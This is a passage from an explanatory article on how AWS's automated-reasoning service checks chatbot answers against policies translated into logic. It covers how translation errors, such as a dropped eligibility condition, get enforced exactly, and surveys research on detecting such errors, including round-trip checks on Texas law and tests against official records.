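The precision would be higher for a chatbot that seldom makes mistakes, because a third of the answers in the test were wrong. If only 5 per cent were wrong and the service's error rates stayed the same, the service would approve about 142 correct answers and one wrong answer of every thousand it checked. But An and colleagues concede that errors made by mechanical editing may not resemble the mistakes of real chatbots. Their expanded data set is also not public, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

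They defend the low recall by arguing that a wrong approval, such as a promise of a loan at 0 per cent interest, does more harm than passing a correct answer to a human agent. The chatbot can also revise a rejected answer using the solver's scenarios. On policies from six businesses, which people had corrected first, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. The service judged these revisions itself, so the figure doesn't show how many were right. The service did remain cautious on the ConditionalQA questions. After up to ten rounds of revision, it had approved an answer to one of 14 questions that the documents could not answer, while four competing methods had approved answers to between 9 and 14.

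The Ryanair case shows the effect of human review. The team wrote 62 tests, 44 with correct answers and 18 with wrong ones. Before this review, the service approved 11 of the correct answers and two of the wrong ones. After people spent several hours correcting the extracted rules, it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones. However, only about a third of the tests were new to the reviewers, and with just 18 wrong answers tested, the true rate of approving wrong answers could still be up to about 15 per cent.

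### A wrong rule, enforced exactly

In logic, a solver is sound if everything it proves follows from the statements it received, which is a stricter requirement than a low error rate. According to AWS, the last step of the service is sound in this sense, but the translations "may contain errors". These errors can enter in two places.

The first source of error is the translation of a question and its answer. If a variable counts months of service and has a vague description, a language model may translate "2 years" as 2 instead of 24. Comparing several translations catches some of these errors. In the ConditionalQA test, this comparison cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10.

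The second is the extraction of the policy, where a mistake affects every later check. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a document that grants parental leave to full-time employees with at least 12 months of service. The extracted rule leaves out the months:

full-time → eligible

A full-time employee who started three months ago asks whether she is eligible for leave, and the chatbot wrongly answers yes. The three language models produce matching translations, in which she is full-time and the answer is "eligible". The solver proves the claim from the faulty rule, which omits the 12-month minimum, and the verdict is VALID. The service may list the three months as untranslated, since the extracted policy has no variable for length of employment. If the extraction had kept that variable but set the minimum at 2 months instead of 12, the verdict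 would still be VALID, and the service would not list the three months as untranslated.

The result is worse if the chatbot correctly answers no. The check returns INVALID, and AWS recommends passing the violated rule back to the chatbot so that it can correct its answer, which would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Without the check, a chatbot might sometimes get the question wrong, but checking against the faulty rule pushes it towards the same mistake every time and supplies a proof for the wrong answer.

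AWS advises customers to test in two stages. They should first review scenarios that the solver generates from the rules alone, such as a full-time employee with three months of service who is eligible for leave. Because this stage doesn't involve translating a question, an implausible scenario points to a faulty rule. They should then test complete questions and answers.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* also recommends having a language model rewrite long or wordy documents as if-then rules before uploading them. This improves the extraction, but the extra translation could make errors harder to find. If the rewriting drops a condition and the customer uploads only the new version, the fidelity report compares the rules with a text that already lacks that condition.

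### Measuring the errors on Texas law

Counting translation errors directly requires a correct translation to compare with, and most policies have none. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett), a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tests an indirect method on 227 rules from Texas law. A language model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again, with no access to earlier steps at each stage. A solver then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model looks for the step that changed the meaning, repairs it and repeats the steps after it, up to three times.

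The team used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, two leading models of early 2026. As a separate check, an older and smaller language model compared the original rule with the English version made from the logic. The last column shows how often it found the two unrelated or contradictory, even though the logical versions agreed:

| Rules | Model | Versions agree at first | Versions agree after repair | Meaning apparently changed despite agreement |
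|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 on traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% |
| 150 on traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% |
| 77 on wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% |
| 77 on wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 20.0% |

These are not ordinary error rates, because two versions may disagree when the first logical version was correct and the translation back into English went wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues also consider the smaller model's judgements noisy, especially on legal text. Still, rules whose versions disagreed after repair showed apparent changes of meaning about twice as often as rules whose versions agreed, so the method detects something real.

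The round-trip check can't detect an omission that persists through every translation. If the first translation drops the 12 months from the leave rule, the English generated from it omits them too, and the second logical version matches the first. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that a qualified expert should review rules that pass the check before they are used in safety-critical systems.

Every repair method failed on the same 26 rules. Some needed a concept that the fixed vocabulary lacked. Others combined several conditions with "and" and "or", contained an exception, or had a numerical limit that depended on another fact. The Ryanair example suggests that such clauses are very common in company policies.

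People make similar mistakes. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) combines a study of errors by language models with an older one of 604,000 incorrect translations by students. Some students reversed a condition. "Only full-time employees are eligible" means that anyone eligible is full-time, but it is easily mistranslated as "anyone full-time is eligible." In the leave policy, this mistake would grant leave to every full-time employee.

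Some published success rates don't measure whether a translation is faithful. *Closing the Loop* cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8 per cent of the results were syntactically valid. A syntactically valid program is one a computer can read, but it may still compute the wrong tax. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (September 2026) points out that a faithful translation and a wrong one may both be satisfiable, so the solver's result doesn't distinguish them. It proposes training a language model to score each translation against the original text.

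### Checking translations against something else

A more direct approach is to translate the same rule several times and have a solver search for a case on which the translations differ. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), Vernie and Grabmair did this with provisions of European Union law and had experts review the cases. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies a similar design to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translates each requirement repeatedly, at a setting that varies its output more, so that unclear wording leads to different formulas.

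Comparing repeated translations with a solver could restore some of what people gain by formalising a text themselves. Protocure's team noticed that their text gave no rate for a "rapid" rise in bilirubin, whereas a language model may pick a plausible number without flagging the gap. The solver can expose the ambiguity if the translations contain different numbers, but not if the model picks the same number every time.

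Official results are a stronger test where they exist. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* describes a study in which competing readings of the Italian electoral law, applied to the 2022 votes, produced different sets of elected deputies, and one reading reproduced the official outcome. In another comparison, a Catala version of the French family benefit rules matched the official calculator and revealed that OpenFisca, another computer version, had omitted a rule. *Law And Order* (October 2026) uses tax forms. A program runs the generated rules on test cases with a known value for every cell of the form, so a mismatch shows which rule needs correcting. A company could similarly test its leave rules against its personnel department's past decisions, although some of those may have been mistaken.

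Other researchers look for guarantees. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a program that derives the possible readings of a sentence by fixed linguistic rules. The program certifies a language model's translation only if the translation is equivalent to one of these readings. This guarantee depends on the assumption that a person would accept every derived reading. In *interwhen* (February 2026), a language model writes a formal specification from a policy, then a checking program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The proof does not cover the step from the policy to the specification, so it would not catch a condition dropped there.

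### Cheaper to write, still costly to review

The strongest argument for these tools is that translating rules by hand takes so long. Protocure's two guidelines took more than a person-year. An and colleagues' software extracted 1,467 rules from a 274-page document, and their corrections to the Ryanair policy took hours. The tasks differ because Protocure also proved properties of plans that unfold over time, but the time saved is large. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) calls translation by hand a constraining assumption. It reports promising results with OpenAI's o3 model from August 2025 and suggests that language models could eventually help turn entire legal systems into logic.

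The models are also improving. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) mentions an experiment on insurance contracts in which o1-preview wrote much more accurate logical queries than GPT-4o, though OpenAI released both in 2024. Results from 2025 may therefore understate what current models can do.

The argument against using language models to write the rules is that the difficult work moves to the review. Someone still has to confirm that each of the 1,467 rules matches the document, and those rules form more than a million pairs that could interact. A solver can search the rules for contradictions, but it can't check whether they match what the people who wrote the policy intended. AWS itself advises that ten well-tested rules are more useful than a hundred untested ones.

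Reviewers can also overlook a great deal. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a study of people reviewing changes to cloud access policies. On the hardest part of the task, only 39 per cent of their judgements were correct, compared with 93 per cent when they had a tool that summarised exactly which requests a policy allows. The language models tested in the paper explained policies fluently but misjudged what the policies permitted, so a chatbot's explanation would be a poor substitute for such a tool.

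On this evidence, a company that carefully reviews a short policy can get a useful check for far less work than before. Skipping the review saves more work but risks enforcing rules that nobody has read. The review also has to continue after the service goes live. AWS recommends that customers deploy a numbered version of the rules, which stays fixed while they edit a draft. If the personnel department shortens the waiting period for leave from 12 months to 6, the deployed version keeps enforcing 12 months until someone replaces it, and it marks the correct new answer INVALID or leaves it undecided.
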